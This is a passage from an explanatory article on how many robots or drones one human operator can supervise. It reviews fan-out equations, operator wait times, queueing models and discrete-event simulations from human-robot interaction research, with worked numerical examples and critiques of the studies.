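Crandall and Cummings argue that a good prediction needs three classes of measurement. Interaction efficiency describes what happens to a robot while the operator works with it, and neglect efficiency describes what happens while it is left alone. The original fan-out equation uses one figure from each of these but leaves out the third class, attention allocation efficiency, which describes how well the operator divides time among the robots. In the experiment, as the team grew, people less often chose the right robot to help, judged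 against an estimate of the best possible choices.

The researchers built a discrete-event simulation, a computer model that steps from one event to the next, out of four parts. Two describe how a robot's state changes with and without the operator's attention. The others describe how long the operator takes to choose a robot and which one they choose. Each part gives the possible outcomes and their probabilities, so the simulation includes bad luck, such as several robots needing help at once. The researchers used data from sessions with four robots to predict the result for eight, running the simulation 10,000 times and averaging the results.

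The simulation followed the observed trends, though it tended to slightly underestimate the number of objects collected and overestimate the number of robots lost. It was less accurate for team sizes far from the one measured, particularly when the data came from two-robot teams. The simulation was based on the incorrect assumption that people would treat eight robots the same way as two. Crandall and Cummings suggest measuring more than one team size to see how behaviour changes, though this requires larger experiments.

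Crandall and Cummings (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, extended the work with 64 people on the same kind of task. They built a model from one version of the system and used it to predict the effects of a different interface or more autonomous vehicles. They describe these predictions as reasonably good. Operators again did best with four to six vehicles.

The 2008 results also cast doubt on the idea that surplus vehicles do little harm. Operators with eight vehicles could have left two outside the maze, and performance would then have levelled off after six. Some did this, but many did not, and the average score appeared to fall. With eight vehicles, the average operator sent more than six into the maze in the first minute. In the last minute, operators issued a rush of new instructions to get vehicles out, often too late. Operators do not necessarily notice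 when they have more vehicles than they can handle, so giving them a large surplus may lower the number that researchers are trying to measure.

### How long the operator thinks a robot can manage

Neglect time is a problem for the fan-out equation partly because researchers have used the term both for how long a robot can work alone and for how long its operator chooses to leave it alone.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes potential fan-out from actual fan-out. Potential fan-out is the upper limit set by how long a robot can operate self-sufficiently. Actual fan-out falls further below this limit as the gap grows between that time and the human's estimate of it.

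The example drone has a neglect time of 240 seconds and an interaction time of 30. If it also works during the interaction, each interaction produces at most 270 seconds of work. An operator can complete one interaction every 30 seconds, so no more than nine drones can be working at once, however long the operator thinks they can manage alone. An operator who thinks they can manage for only 120 seconds returns to each one after that time and can supervise only five. One who thinks they can manage for 480 seconds visits each of nine drones every 510 seconds, so each is idle for almost half the time and, on average, fewer than five are working.

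Perkins and colleagues tested the 2025 model against the two most common fan-out models. Both older models overestimated fan-out, as the researchers had expected, and the new one was more accurate. Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, who worked with humanoid soccer robots, had already objected in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that the standard measure assumes ideal conditions. In the 2025 model, part of the error comes from the operator's judgement, which designers can try to improve with training or a better display.

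To use the model, researchers have to find out what operators think. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes two simulations based on escape rooms, in which a player directs robots to find keys and open locks before time runs out. In the simpler one, the player estimates during each interaction how long the robot will work independently. The player then cannot watch the robot continuously and sees only a countdown and a projected path based on that estimate. The robots travel in straight lines at a set speed, so the software can calculate exactly how long each one needs.

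The second simulation has walls, other traffic and robots that can carry out a queue of tasks. A player may interrupt a robot before it has finished, so the software estimates how long it could have continued. If a robot has worked for 20 seconds when the player steps in and has 35 seconds of its planned path left, the software estimates its self-sufficient time as 55 seconds. This estimate will be wrong if traffic would have forced the robot to take another route, and Perkins and colleagues note that heavy traffic might require calibrating the estimate.

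In *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams*, Perkins, Sevil and Johnson (2025) repeated the comparison in a new test setting, where uncertainty came from the environment, the robots' behaviour and the interactions. The new model was again more accurate than the two older ones. After they corrected for measurement error, its predictions also stayed within a fixed bound, whereas the older models have no such bound.

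In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) draws on these ideas and a further experiment with group commands. He concludes that the number of robots one person can handle depends on how well the operator's attention matches the robots' ability, so greater autonomy alone is not enough. In the drone example, doubling the neglect time to 480 seconds does not increase the number of drones an operator can handle if the operator still returns to each one after 120 seconds.

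All this evidence comes from one research group testing its own model in simulation. Asking players for an estimate may also change their behaviour, since people supervising real robots rarely have to give one. The escape-room software treats any activity as acceptable performance, so a robot carrying the wrong key counts towards fan-out.

Whether older models overestimate fan-out also depends on where the neglect time comes from. Crandall and Cummings got fan-out estimates that were too low when they used NT/IT + 1 with data from their smaller teams.

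## Why vehicles wait for the operator

The fan-out equation leaves out the time a vehicle waits because its operator is busy with another vehicle or has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added these delays to the equation and used their four-drone simulator to measure how long drones waited.

### Three sources of delay

A vehicle waits while the operator interacts with it. If a drone is heading into a threat area and the operator takes 40 seconds to work out a new route, the drone stays on the wrong course for that time. These waits are short and frequent when someone steers a robot by hand, but they can be long when the operator has to plan a new mission.

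A vehicle also waits in line while the operator deals with another. If two drones need new routes at the same moment, the second waits until the operator has finished planning the first one's route.

The third source of delay is the operator not knowing that a vehicle needs help. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this wait to a loss of situation awareness, and it can last from seconds to minutes. An overloaded or bored operator may miss a problem. Gradual faults, such as navigation drift, are harder to spot than an engine failure.

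The revised equation is

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1,

where wait time (WT) is the time a vehicle needs attention but does not get it. It includes waits in line and waits for unnoticed problems. It leaves out the wait during the interaction, which is already part of interaction time.

If the example drone (neglect time 240 seconds, interaction time 30 seconds) also waits an average of 50 seconds each time it needs help, its fan-out falls from 9 to 240/(30 + 50) + 1 = 4.

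Cummings and Mitchell put waiting time in the denominator because a waiting vehicle should already be getting the operator's attention. In effect, they treat a drone that waits 50 seconds and then gets 30 seconds of attention as one that needs 80 seconds of attention. They do not claim the result predicts exactly how many vehicles a person can control.

### Measuring the waits

Nine of the 12 people in the experiment had flying experience, but none had operated military drones. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person used one of four versions of the decision support:

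- the manual version listed target times and expected arrival times in a table
- the passive version showed the same information as a coloured timeline covering the next 15 minutes
- the active version added software that highlighted periods when several drones would need the operator at once, and recommended moving a target's scheduled time
- the super-active version had the timeline but no recommendations, and the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, subject to the 30-second veto

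Three people used each version. Everyone did both the quiet session, which had seven changes of plan, and the busy one, which had 13, in varying order. Both sessions had 19 targets. In the busy one, two or three changes sometimes came within a minute of each other.

In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) sorted the waits by assuming that an operator was attending to whichever drone he or she had selected on the screen. If the selected drone was the one in trouble, they recorded an interaction wait. If the operator was busy with another drone and turned to the waiting one soon afterwards, they recorded a wait in line. They classed all other waits as unnoticed problems.

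| Source of delay | Mean per session | Range | Correlation with score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction | 81.5 seconds | 19–299 | −0.26 |
| Waiting in line | 35.0 seconds | 0–182 | −0.59 |
| Unnoticed problem | 263.7 seconds | 10–831 | −0.89 |

These means are totals for a whole session, whereas the equation uses the wait per interaction. Waits in line and unnoticed problems add up to 298.7 seconds per session. If a session had 30 interactions, that would be about ten seconds each, and the example drone's fan-out would fall from nine to seven. Putting the whole 298.7 seconds into the equation with a neglect time of 240 seconds would wrongly give a fan-out below two.

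Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of waiting time in the quiet sessions and 72 percent in the busy ones. They were less common than the other two causes of waiting, but the waits lasted much longer on average. Typically, a drone circled over a target because the operator had forgotten to fire, or flew into a threat area and the operator didn't try to redirect it.

The correlation of −0.89 means that people with more unnoticed waiting tended strongly to score worse. This is partly because missed targets affected both measurements. Operators lost points for each missed target, and the researchers also counted it as 30 seconds of waiting, the length of the arming and firing period.

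Some of the "unnoticed" waiting may also have been deliberate. Mitchell and colleagues describe an operator who became confused about one drone's route, tried several wrong routes, and gave up on its remaining targets. The drone circled for more than seven minutes while the operator successfully ran two of the others. The operator may have known the drone was waiting, but the sorting rule has no category for a drone the operator chose to abandon.

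An overloaded operator could do better by temporarily abandoning some drones. Cummings and Mitchell compare two such operators in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. One concentrated on two of the four drones at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four, but left one circling for nearly five minutes, sent another through a threat area, and missed six targets.

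In the busy sessions, adding wait times to the fan-out equation lowered predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the decision support. For the example drone, an average wait of about 20 seconds per interaction would produce the smaller loss, and about 92 seconds would produce the larger.

### Why scheduling recommendations backfired

The active version was meant to help operators spread out their work, but its users had the lowest scores in the busy sessions. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that these operators were not effectively controlling even their four drones.

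The software highlighted possible clashes up to 15 minutes ahead. Those predicted for the next five minutes were very likely to happen, while those 10 to 15 minutes away were much less likely. Under pressure, operators treated them all as equally likely and tried to perfect the whole schedule, even when a drone might need help at once. The software's recommendations could also create more work, because moving one target's time removed the clash on the screen but could make the same drone late for its next target.

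Some operators kept asking headquarters for a later strike time until the last possible moment. The chance of approval for a request made t seconds before the deadline was

1 − e^(−t/450).

This gives a chance of approval of 86 percent at 15 minutes before the deadline, 49 percent at five minutes and 12 percent at one minute. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that operators overestimated their chances of a late approval. But operators could ask again after each refusal, and each answer took five seconds, so someone who started a minute before the deadline could make 12 requests. If the simulator decided each one independently, the chance that at least one would succeed was 58 percent. Persistence may therefore have been a reasonable way to save that one target, although the other three drones got no attention during that minute.

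People with the plain table did better than the researchers expected. They asked for delays only when they were about to miss a target. They also looked back and forth between their two screens, because they had to compare the times in the table with the clock on the map. Many people with the passive or active timeline rarely looked at the map, and some flew drones through threat areas marked on it.

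Mitchell and colleagues think the poor results may be specific to this design, which did not limit how many clashes it highlighted or show how uncertain they were. A version that highlighted only clashes in the next five minutes might have worked much better. The results therefore do not show that scheduling advice is harmful in general.

### Why a veto did not remove the waits

Operators of the super-active version had the highest scores and the least waiting, but including wait times in the prediction still cut their estimated capacity by 36 percent. The computer could arm and fire on schedule, but it could not change the plan. The operator still had to notice a new threat area, an order to remove a target, or a drone that had stopped following its route. This kind of automation removes waits for expected events, but unexpected events are still left to a person who has been less involved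 in the mission.

The arithmetic probably contributed too, because a given wait causes a larger percentage loss in fan-out when interactions are short. If interactions take 30 seconds, a ten-second wait lowers the example drone's fan-out from nine to seven, a loss of 22 percent. If they take ten seconds, the same wait lowers it from 25 to 13, a loss of 48 percent. The super-active version took over many of the operator's tasks and shortened interaction waits, so the remaining delays caused a larger percentage loss.

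Observers rated the super-active group highest for understanding the current situation, but the group was no better at anticipating what would happen next. They also took as long as the people with the plain table to answer questions in the chat box, which suggests they had little attention to spare. Mitchell and colleagues think keeping track of a mission takes more mental effort when a computer is carrying it out.

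Fewer waits did not mean fewer serious mistakes. Across all four versions, operators destroyed seven targets in the busy sessions after headquarters had cancelled the strikes, and one in the quiet sessions. Such strikes seemed more common with the manual and super-active versions, but the numbers were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Time spent on a wrong action is counted as waiting, but a strike on the wrong target might add only ten seconds, because arming and firing took about that long in all. Fan-out is therefore a poor guide to whether [a veto is enough of a check on weapons](#).

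### What three people per version can establish

With three people per version, one unusually good or bad operator could change that version's result considerably, and Cummings and Mitchell caution against generalizing from so few people. Unnoticed waiting did not differ significantly across the four versions overall, but in the busy sessions it was significantly longer with the active version than with the super-active one. The finding that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting is more reliable, because it held for all four versions and both kinds of session.

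Every session had four drones, so the experiment never tested its fan-out figures by giving operators the number of drones the revised equation predicted. It also couldn't show how waits change with the size of the fleet. This weakens the researchers' broader conclusion that one person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, however autonomous, because some problems will always go unnoticed. The equation implies such a limit only if waits grow along with neglect time. If the wait stays at 50 seconds, raising the example drone's neglect time from 240 to 2,400 seconds raises its fan-out from 4 to 31.

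The simulator also ran about four times faster than real time. A drone in a real mission would therefore take about four times as long to reach its next target, but the operator's thinking time would not increase as much. If the example drone's neglect time of 240 seconds came from such a simulator, the real figure would be 960 seconds, and the original equation would give a fan-out of 33. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the faster pace made the workload more realistic, because the simulated task was simpler than a real strike. That is plausible, but the faster pace makes the percentage losses more useful than any number of drones calculated from the data.

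### Regaining the picture after a switch

Part of the wait during an interaction is the time an operator needs to reorient after turning to a different vehicle. Cummings and Mitchell call this the cognitive reorientation wait, and it largely corresponds to Olsen and Goodrich's context switching.

The experiment could not measure reorientation separately because the software recorded when an operator selected a drone and when they gave it a command, but not when they understood the problem. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that physiological measurements or a more carefully designed scenario might reveal that moment.

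Switching can also cause the operator to miss other problems. An operator watching for alerts expects interruptions, but one absorbed in planning a route is less likely to notice them. Mitchell and colleagues expected this conflict to make switching slower and more prone to error.

Scholtz (2004), in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, used a technical assessment of semi-autonomous ground vehicles to estimate how long each class of intervention took and how long the operator needed to acquire situation awareness for it. She concluded that one operator could feasibly control two vehicles in either arid or wooded terrain. An operator could also control one vehicle while doing another task, but only certain other tasks would work, and the operator would still need a way to keep track of the vehicle.

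The time an operator needs to regain an understanding of a vehicle's situation can make a large difference to the fan-out estimate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a vehicle drives alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. The fan-out equation gives five vehicles. If the operator first needs 60 seconds to understand the situation, each interaction takes 90 seconds and the equation gives only two. An estimate based only on the time spent giving commands would therefore be too high.

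Terrain may affect both times. In the field study *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving*, Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2004) compared the number and type of interventions, and the time operators took to gain situation awareness, in two terrains. Remote operators of automated cars also have to gain situation awareness when a car asks for help, because they know less about its surroundings than someone sitting inside. Mutzenich (2022) studied how long this takes and whether extra information from the scene helps.

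### Does a waiting vehicle use up the operator's time?

Reorientation should count as interaction time because the operator can do nothing else during it. While a vehicle waits in line, it is idle but the operator is working on another one. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that the second vehicle's wait is the same period as the first vehicle's interaction. Adding the wait to interaction time therefore counts the same seconds of the operator's time twice.

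The example drone shows how large this error can be. With ten drones, each one works for 240 seconds of every 300-second round, waits for 30 and has the operator's attention for 30. The revised equation gives 240/(30 + 30) + 1 = 5, even though this operator is serving ten. The tenth drone adds nothing, since an average of eight are working at any moment with either nine or ten, but the waiting does not reduce the operator's capacity to five.

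Unnoticed problems are a stronger case for the revised equation. Cummings and Mitchell describe these as periods when the operator was not engaged in any other task. If an operator loses 50 seconds this way before every 30-second interaction, each interaction does take up 80 seconds, and four drones is the right answer. This assumes each lapse delays only one drone. If two drones need help during the same 50 seconds, adding 50 seconds to the interaction time of each counts the same lapse twice.

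Waits in line made up about an eighth of the waiting that the revised equation adds, so removing them would not change the experiment's results much. They would matter more with a larger fleet, where lines are longer.

The revised equation is easier to defend as a standard of service than as a limit on the operator. It gives the fleet size at which, on average, one vehicle is either waiting or receiving attention. In the example, with four drones and a 50-second wait, each drone spends 80 of every 320 seconds waiting or receiving attention, which averages to one drone at any moment. The operator is busy for only 120 of those 320 seconds, or 37.5 percent, and could serve more drones if longer waits were acceptable.

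This may explain why adding wait times gave Crandall and Cummings a supposed upper bound below the number of robots their operators actually managed.

Whether a wait is acceptable depends on what the vehicle is doing. The original plan in the simulator brought each drone to its target 30 seconds early, so a drone could wait 20 seconds on the way and still arrive on time. A wait of 60 seconds could make it miss the target. The equation uses only the average wait, so ten harmless waits of 20 seconds give the same result as nine waits of zero and one of 200. Queueing models can estimate how often long waits occur.

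## Queueing models and simulations of the operator

Queueing models treat the operator as a server and the vehicles as customers, and they let neglect times and interaction times vary.

Drones waiting for an operator form a finite-source queue, in which a fixed number of customers leave after each service and return later. A drone already waiting for help makes no further requests, so the line can never be longer than the fleet, whereas new customers keep arriving at a shop however long the line is. Factories have used this kind of queue to model a mechanic who looks after a row of machines.

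The difference matters with nine of the example drones (neglect time 240 seconds, interaction time 30 seconds). If each drone made a request every 240 seconds even while waiting, the operator would have 270 seconds of work every 240 seconds, and the line would keep growing. In the finite-source queue, a drone that joins the line makes no more requests until the operator serves it, so the line can't grow indefinitely.

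### The finite-source formula

In the simplest queueing model, one operator takes requests in the order they arrive, and times are exponentially distributed, so many are short and a few are long. If interactions average 30 seconds, 63 percent are shorter than average and 5 percent take more than 90 seconds.

With N drones, the share of time in which the operator is idle is

P₀ = 1 / Σ [N!/(N − n)!] × (IT/NT)ⁿ, summed from n = 0 to N.

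Each term in the sum gives the relative likelihood that n drones are waiting or receiving attention. For six drones, IT/NT is 0.125 and the sum is

1 + 0.750 + 0.469 + 0.234 + 0.088 + 0.022 + 0.003 = 2.566.

The operator is therefore idle 1/2.566 = 39 percent of the time and busy 61 percent.

The mean wait follows from this. An operator who is busy 61 percent of the time, at 30 seconds per request, completes one request every 49 seconds. With six drones, each gets its turn every 295 seconds on average. Neglect time and interaction time account for 270 of those seconds, which leaves a wait of 25. In general,

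mean wait = N × IT/(1 − P₀) − NT − IT.

| Drones | Operator busy | Mean wait | Waits over two minutes | Drones working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 52% | 18 seconds | 2% | 4.2 |
| 6 | 61% | 25 seconds | 4% | 4.9 |
| 9 | 83% | 57 seconds | 15% | 6.6 |
| 12 | 95% | 110 seconds | 39% | 7.6 |

The last column counts only drones in their neglect time. With constant times, eight of the nine drones would be working at any moment. When the times vary, the number working falls to 6.6. The operator is idle 17 percent of the time, but the average request waits almost a minute.

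Going from nine drones to 12 adds one working drone and nearly doubles the mean wait. Even a very large fleet could keep no more than eight working.

With six drones, about half the requests get immediate attention, but 4 percent wait more than two minutes. If every request came from a drone that could glide for only two minutes, the operator would lose a drone about every 20 minutes.

Assuming exponential interaction times probably makes these waits too long, because real interactions of one kind tend to vary less. Under this assumption, neglect times affect the results only through their average. The model also assumes that the operator notices every request immediately and that the drones run into trouble independently, both of which make the waits too short. The second assumption fails when, for example, a storm crosses all six routes.

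### A team that fits its own waits

Cummings and Mitchell's revised fan-out equation adds wait time to interaction time, so using it requires an estimate of the wait. The finite-source queue model provides one, but the wait grows with the number of vehicles. The fleet size assumed in the queue model therefore can be no larger than the fleet size the equation gives for that wait.

Five drones pass this test. They wait 18 seconds on average, and 240/(30 + 18) + 1 gives 6. Six drones wait 25 seconds, and 240/(30 + 25) + 1 gives 5.4, which is less than six. Five is therefore the largest team that passes.

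Putting the wait measured with nine drones into the equation gives a capacity of 3.8, and using the wait measured with 12 drones gives 2.7. The estimated capacity for the same operator and the same drones thus ranges from two to six, depending on the fleet size used to measure the wait.

An average of 0.83 drones are waiting for or receiving attention in a fleet of five, and 1.12 in a fleet of six, so the equation's standard of one falls between the two. This standard is strict because it leaves the operator idle almost half the time.

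### Ten robots on average

Engineers often calculate only the average load on the operator. In *Reverse to Advance*, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to do tasks such as fitting a disk over a rod. The robot alternated between doing and undoing each task, so it usually reset the scene itself. When a reset failed, the robot paused and a person restored the scene.

They recorded how long the robot ran by itself and how long the person spent on these repairs, and estimated the load from N robots as

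utilization = N × intervention time/autonomous time.

In the disk task, the person spent 21 seconds on repairs for 2,472 seconds of autonomous running. Ten such robots would keep one operator busy 8.5 percent of the time. The figures for the other three tasks were 22.3, 23.6 and 30.8 percent.

Qiao and colleagues warn that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". The highest average load, 31 percent, comes from a task with 42 seconds of repairs per run. If those 42 seconds were a single repair and all ten robots failed together, the last robot would wait more than six minutes for the operator. Qiao and colleagues suggest staggering the robots' cycles and queueing any remaining alerts, but they could not test this because they had only one robot.

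### Nehme's simulation

The finite-source formula works for one kind of vehicle with one kind of request. *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, 2009) presents a discrete-event simulation for mixed teams, in which vehicles differ in how often they need help and for how long. *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, Mekdeci and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier version.

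The simulation has three sources of work for the operator. A vehicle generates an event when it reaches a part of the mission that requires a person, for example to check an image. The operator creates an event by choosing to improve a plan that would have worked anyway. The environment generates the rest, for example when a new threat area appears on a route.

Environmental events arrive at random intervals regardless of what the operator is doing, but a vehicle's own events depend on what the operator has already done. For example, a drone cannot send a second image for checking until the operator has dealt with the first and the drone has flown to the next site. Nehme models this by sending each event round a loop between the operator and an imaginary second server, where it stays until the vehicle next needs that kind of help. This is the finite-source queue again, applied separately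 to each kind of request, so one drone can be waiting for a new route and an image check at the same time. One event can also trigger another, with a set probability.

Each kind of event has its own distribution of service times, which include the time the operator needs to switch context and decide. Finishing one event can change the next. For example, if the operator shortens a drone's route, its next image arrives sooner.

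The simulation also needs a switching strategy, a rule for choosing the operator's next request. The operator may take requests in order of arrival or take the most important first. In either case the operator finishes the current job before starting another.

### The cost of being too busy or too idle

Nehme also modelled the delay before an operator notices a request, which he assumed depends on how busy the operator has recently been. The delay is shortest at moderate utilization and grows as utilization rises or falls from there, because an overloaded operator has no time to look around and an idle one stops paying attention. The simulation adds this delay to the time before each of a vehicle's own requests reaches the operator.

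The argument for this curve starts from the Yerkes–Dodson law, a 1908 finding about stimulus strength and learning that psychologists later extended to arousal and performance. Nehme takes busy time as a measure of arousal. Since performance depends on arousal, and other researchers had used performance to measure situation awareness, he infers that situation awareness depends on busy time. This inference is weak because performance can fall for reasons unrelated to awareness, such as when the operator sees a problem but has too little time to act on it.

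He therefore looked for the curve in data. In an online experiment, 74 people each supervised five simulated vehicles for ten minutes. When a vehicle reached a site, the operator panned and zoomed its camera to find an object such as a swimming pool or a helipad. Operators also had to steer vehicles around threat areas that kept moving. There were three types of team:

- five identical aircraft with cameras
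- three of these aircraft and two slower underwater vehicles
- two of the aircraft, two underwater vehicles and a high-altitude aircraft that revealed what to look for at new sites and needed only a click

Nehme measured how long people took to react after a threat area crossed a vehicle's path and compared this delay with how busy they were during the same two-and-a-half-minute interval. In all three teams, people took longer to react when they were busy 80 to 90 percent of the time than when they were busy 60 to 70 percent of the time.

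The evidence is weaker for the other end of the curve, where people are less busy. In the second team, people busy 30 to 40 percent of the time reacted more slowly than those busy 40 to 70 percent, but in the third, people busy 30 to 40 percent of the time reacted faster than those busy 60 to 70 percent. A ten-minute session is also too short to show much about boredom.

Even at the busy end, the rise in delay may come partly from threats waiting in a queue rather than from operators failing to notice them. A camera search took about 25 seconds, and an operator in the middle of one may have seen the threat and decided to finish the search first. Nehme chose threats for this measurement because operators had been told to put them first, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. If some of the delay is queueing, the simulation counts it twice, once in the queue and once in the curve.

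Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) call the delay "wait times due to operator attention inefficiencies", a more cautious name, in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*. They report that higher utilization goes with longer waits, and that adding this relation to the simulation helped it reproduce data and predict results for other teams. Their experiment also had 74 participants and a mixed fleet, and appears to be the same one, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

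### Reproducing and predicting the results

To test the simulation, Nehme fitted its distributions to the recorded sessions and ran 5,000 simulated missions. For all three teams, the simulated score, waiting time and busy time fell within the 95 percent confidence intervals of the human averages. But the inputs came from the same sessions as those averages, so the test mainly checked that the parts of the model fit together.

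In a harder test, Nehme predicted the results of the other two teams from the data for the second team, which had three aircraft and two underwater vehicles. He changed only the values that would differ with the new vehicles. The predictions for five identical aircraft were again within the confidence intervals. Those for the third team were less accurate, and underestimated the busy time and overestimated the score.

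The third team had changed how people worked. They were busy 54 percent of the time instead of 64, spent 27.6 seconds on each search instead of 24.4, and more often searched first and improved routes later. The simulation still predicted the right waiting time, but only because two errors cancelled out. Its shorter searches made the predicted waits too short, and its outdated strategy made them too long.

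Nehme also used data from Crandall and Cummings's task with two to eight ground robots. When software assigned the robots' goals, the simulation reproduced the scores for every team size, and the busy times for all but the two-robot teams. When people assigned the goals, it reproduced the scores only for four and six robots and the busy times only for six and eight. With two robots, people gave themselves more work than necessary, and the simulation underestimated how busy they were.

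The model fit these data worst with no noticing delay and slightly better with a plain U-shaped delay curve. It fit best with a curve that had no delay when the operator was busy 30 to 70 percent of the time and rose steeply outside that range. Nehme chose the steepness of that curve to minimize the error on these same data, so a better fit was to be expected.

The simulation predicts averages better than extremes. Simulated waits and scores varied less than real ones because every simulated operator follows the same strategy and the curve gives only an average delay for each level of busyness. The simulation will therefore tend to underestimate how often very long waits occur. Nehme suggests replacing the single strategy and the average delays with probability distributions, which would require collecting much more data.

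Waiting time is also the result most sensitive to errors in the inputs, especially interaction times, so designers should measure these carefully. With nine of the example drones, the finite-source formula gives a mean wait of 57 seconds. The wait rises to 71 seconds if the interaction time is 10 percent longer, but only to 65 seconds if the neglect time is 10 percent shorter.

### Finding the cause of a wait

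A simulation can divide a wait into its causes and test a remedy for each. In Nehme's simulation of five identical aircraft, camera searches waited an average of 39.5 seconds. Queues accounted for 72 percent of this wait, and the operator's slowness to notice accounted for 28 percent. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, unnoticed problems had caused more than seven times as much waiting as queues.

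The main cause of waiting probably depends on the pace of the mission and how clearly vehicles signal that they need help, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Nehme's operators were busy almost constantly, so vehicles often queued, and a flashing signal marked each vehicle that had reached its site. Cummings and Mitchell's operators had longer quiet periods and fewer but less obvious problems.

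Nehme then changed one input at a time to see how much less time the searches spent in line:

| Change | Reduction in time spent in line |
| --- | --- |
| Halving the search time | 71% |
| Doubling the time between searches | 47% |
| Removing one aircraft | 40% |
| Searching before improving routes | 32% |

Halving the search time had the largest effect because it shortens each job and delays fewer vehicles in the queue. It may also be the hardest change to make, since a person needs some minimum time to recognize an object.

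Differences between vehicles can lengthen the queue even when the total work stays the same. Nehme simulated three vehicles with the same average search time, then made one slower to deal with and another faster by an equal amount. Operators were no busier, but waits began to rise once the spread exceeded 40 percent, when the average search times were 17, 28 and 39 seconds. A long job delays everything behind it, and a short job elsewhere does not make up for that delay. Using one average interaction time for a mixed fleet will therefore underestimate waits.

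The simulation also estimated the effect of each additional vehicle. For one to five identical aircraft, it predicted 4, 7, 10, 12 and 14 objects found, with average waits of 11, 15, 20, 28 and 39 seconds. A seventh aircraft would have increased the number of objects found by 2.5 percent and the wait by 32 percent. Nehme gave slightly more weight to objects than to waits, capped busy time at 70 percent, and recommended four aircraft instead of five.

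He tested this on 14 new people with four aircraft. Their waits were about 20 seconds shorter than the earlier group's, compared with a predicted reduction of about 12 seconds. Their busy time was about five percentage points lower, compared with a predicted nine. They also found 1.5 more objects, where the simulation had predicted slightly fewer, but this difference was not statistically significant. The recommendation was good, and the simulation correctly predicted that waits and busy time would fall. It is less clear that it could predict whether the fifth aircraft helped or hurt the mission.

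In *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, Cummings and Mekdeci (2009) extended the approach to teams of three operators who share the work. Their simulation reproduced the averages in all four versions of an experiment, but they wanted more data before relying on its predictions.

### Holding back the next task

In these models, requests reach the operator as soon as they arise or the operator notices them. Other models add software that releases queued tasks to the operator, and are used to study when it should release the next one.

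Some of them assume that a person's speed depends on recent workload. Jog, La and colleagues (2019), in *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component*, describe a measure of workload that gradually forgets the past:

new workload = α × old workload + (1 − α) × current activity,

where activity is 1 if the operator is busy and 0 if not, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the past fades. Suppose α is 0.9 per minute and workload stands at 80 percent. A minute of rest lowers it to 72 percent, and a minute of work raises it to 82.

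Ketan Savla and Emilio Frazzoli studied an operator whose service time depends on a measure of this kind. They proposed a policy in which the software releases a task only when the operator is free and recent workload is below a threshold. For tasks of equal size that arrive at regular intervals, they proved that a suitable threshold lets the operator sustain the highest possible arrival rate without the queue growing endlessly.

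Making an operator rest could increase the amount of work done if a heavy recent workload slows the operator down. In an invented example, an operator takes 30 seconds per request when recent workload is below 70 percent and 45 seconds when it is higher. Requests that arrive every 50 seconds can then keep the operator either fast or slow. A fresh operator is busy 60 percent of the time and stays fast, while an operator who has just been through a rush needs 45 seconds per request, is busy 90 percent of the time, and stays slow.

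The threshold policy gets the operator out of the slow state by holding requests back until workload falls. An operator who works without a break in the slow state completes 80 requests an hour, while one who works at full speed but only 70 percent of the time completes 84. This advantage depends on how much people slow down. If the slow operator needed 40 seconds per request instead of 45, working without a break would give 90 requests an hour, more than the 84 completed with rests.

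Nehme's data show little of this slowing. Searches took 24.3 seconds with the busiest team of vehicles and 27.6 with the least busy. Because the teams were different and the sessions lasted only ten minutes, the data do not rule out slowing after hours of work. They suggest that a busy operator's vehicles wait longer mainly because the operator reaches them late.

The policy also works only if requests can wait. Software can delay an image for a minute without harm, but delaying a warning that a drone is about to enter a threat area defeats the purpose of having an operator.

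### Dropping tasks

Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, model the operator's accuracy and leave out recent workload. In their model, the probability that an operator decides correctly about a camera feed is low at first, rises steeply after a critical viewing time, and then levels off. The software tells the operator how long to spend on each feed.

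Suppose an operator has 100 seconds for ten images, and the chance of spotting a target in an image is 2 percent after 10 seconds, 50 percent after 20, 88 percent after 25 and 99 percent after 33. Spending 10 seconds on each of the ten images yields 0.2 correct answers on average. Five images at 20 seconds yield 2.5, four at 25 seconds yield 3.5, and three at 33 seconds yield 3. The operator therefore does best by spending 25 seconds on each of four images and skipping the other six.

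Srivastava and colleagues prove that when the tasks are identical and the total time is fixed, the best plan gives some tasks equal time and the rest none. If tasks also lose value while they wait, the best time per task shrinks as the penalty for delay grows. Once it reaches a critical length, it drops to zero, because a glance too short to be accurate takes time but achieves almost nothing.

This improves on models that treat every completed request as a success, because an operator who spends only 10 seconds on each image clears the queue quickly but is nearly always wrong. However, the model does not penalize wrong decisions, and it assumes that dropping a task loses only that task's value. A drone whose request is dropped may continue to need help, or crash.

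### Vehicles that choose whether to wait

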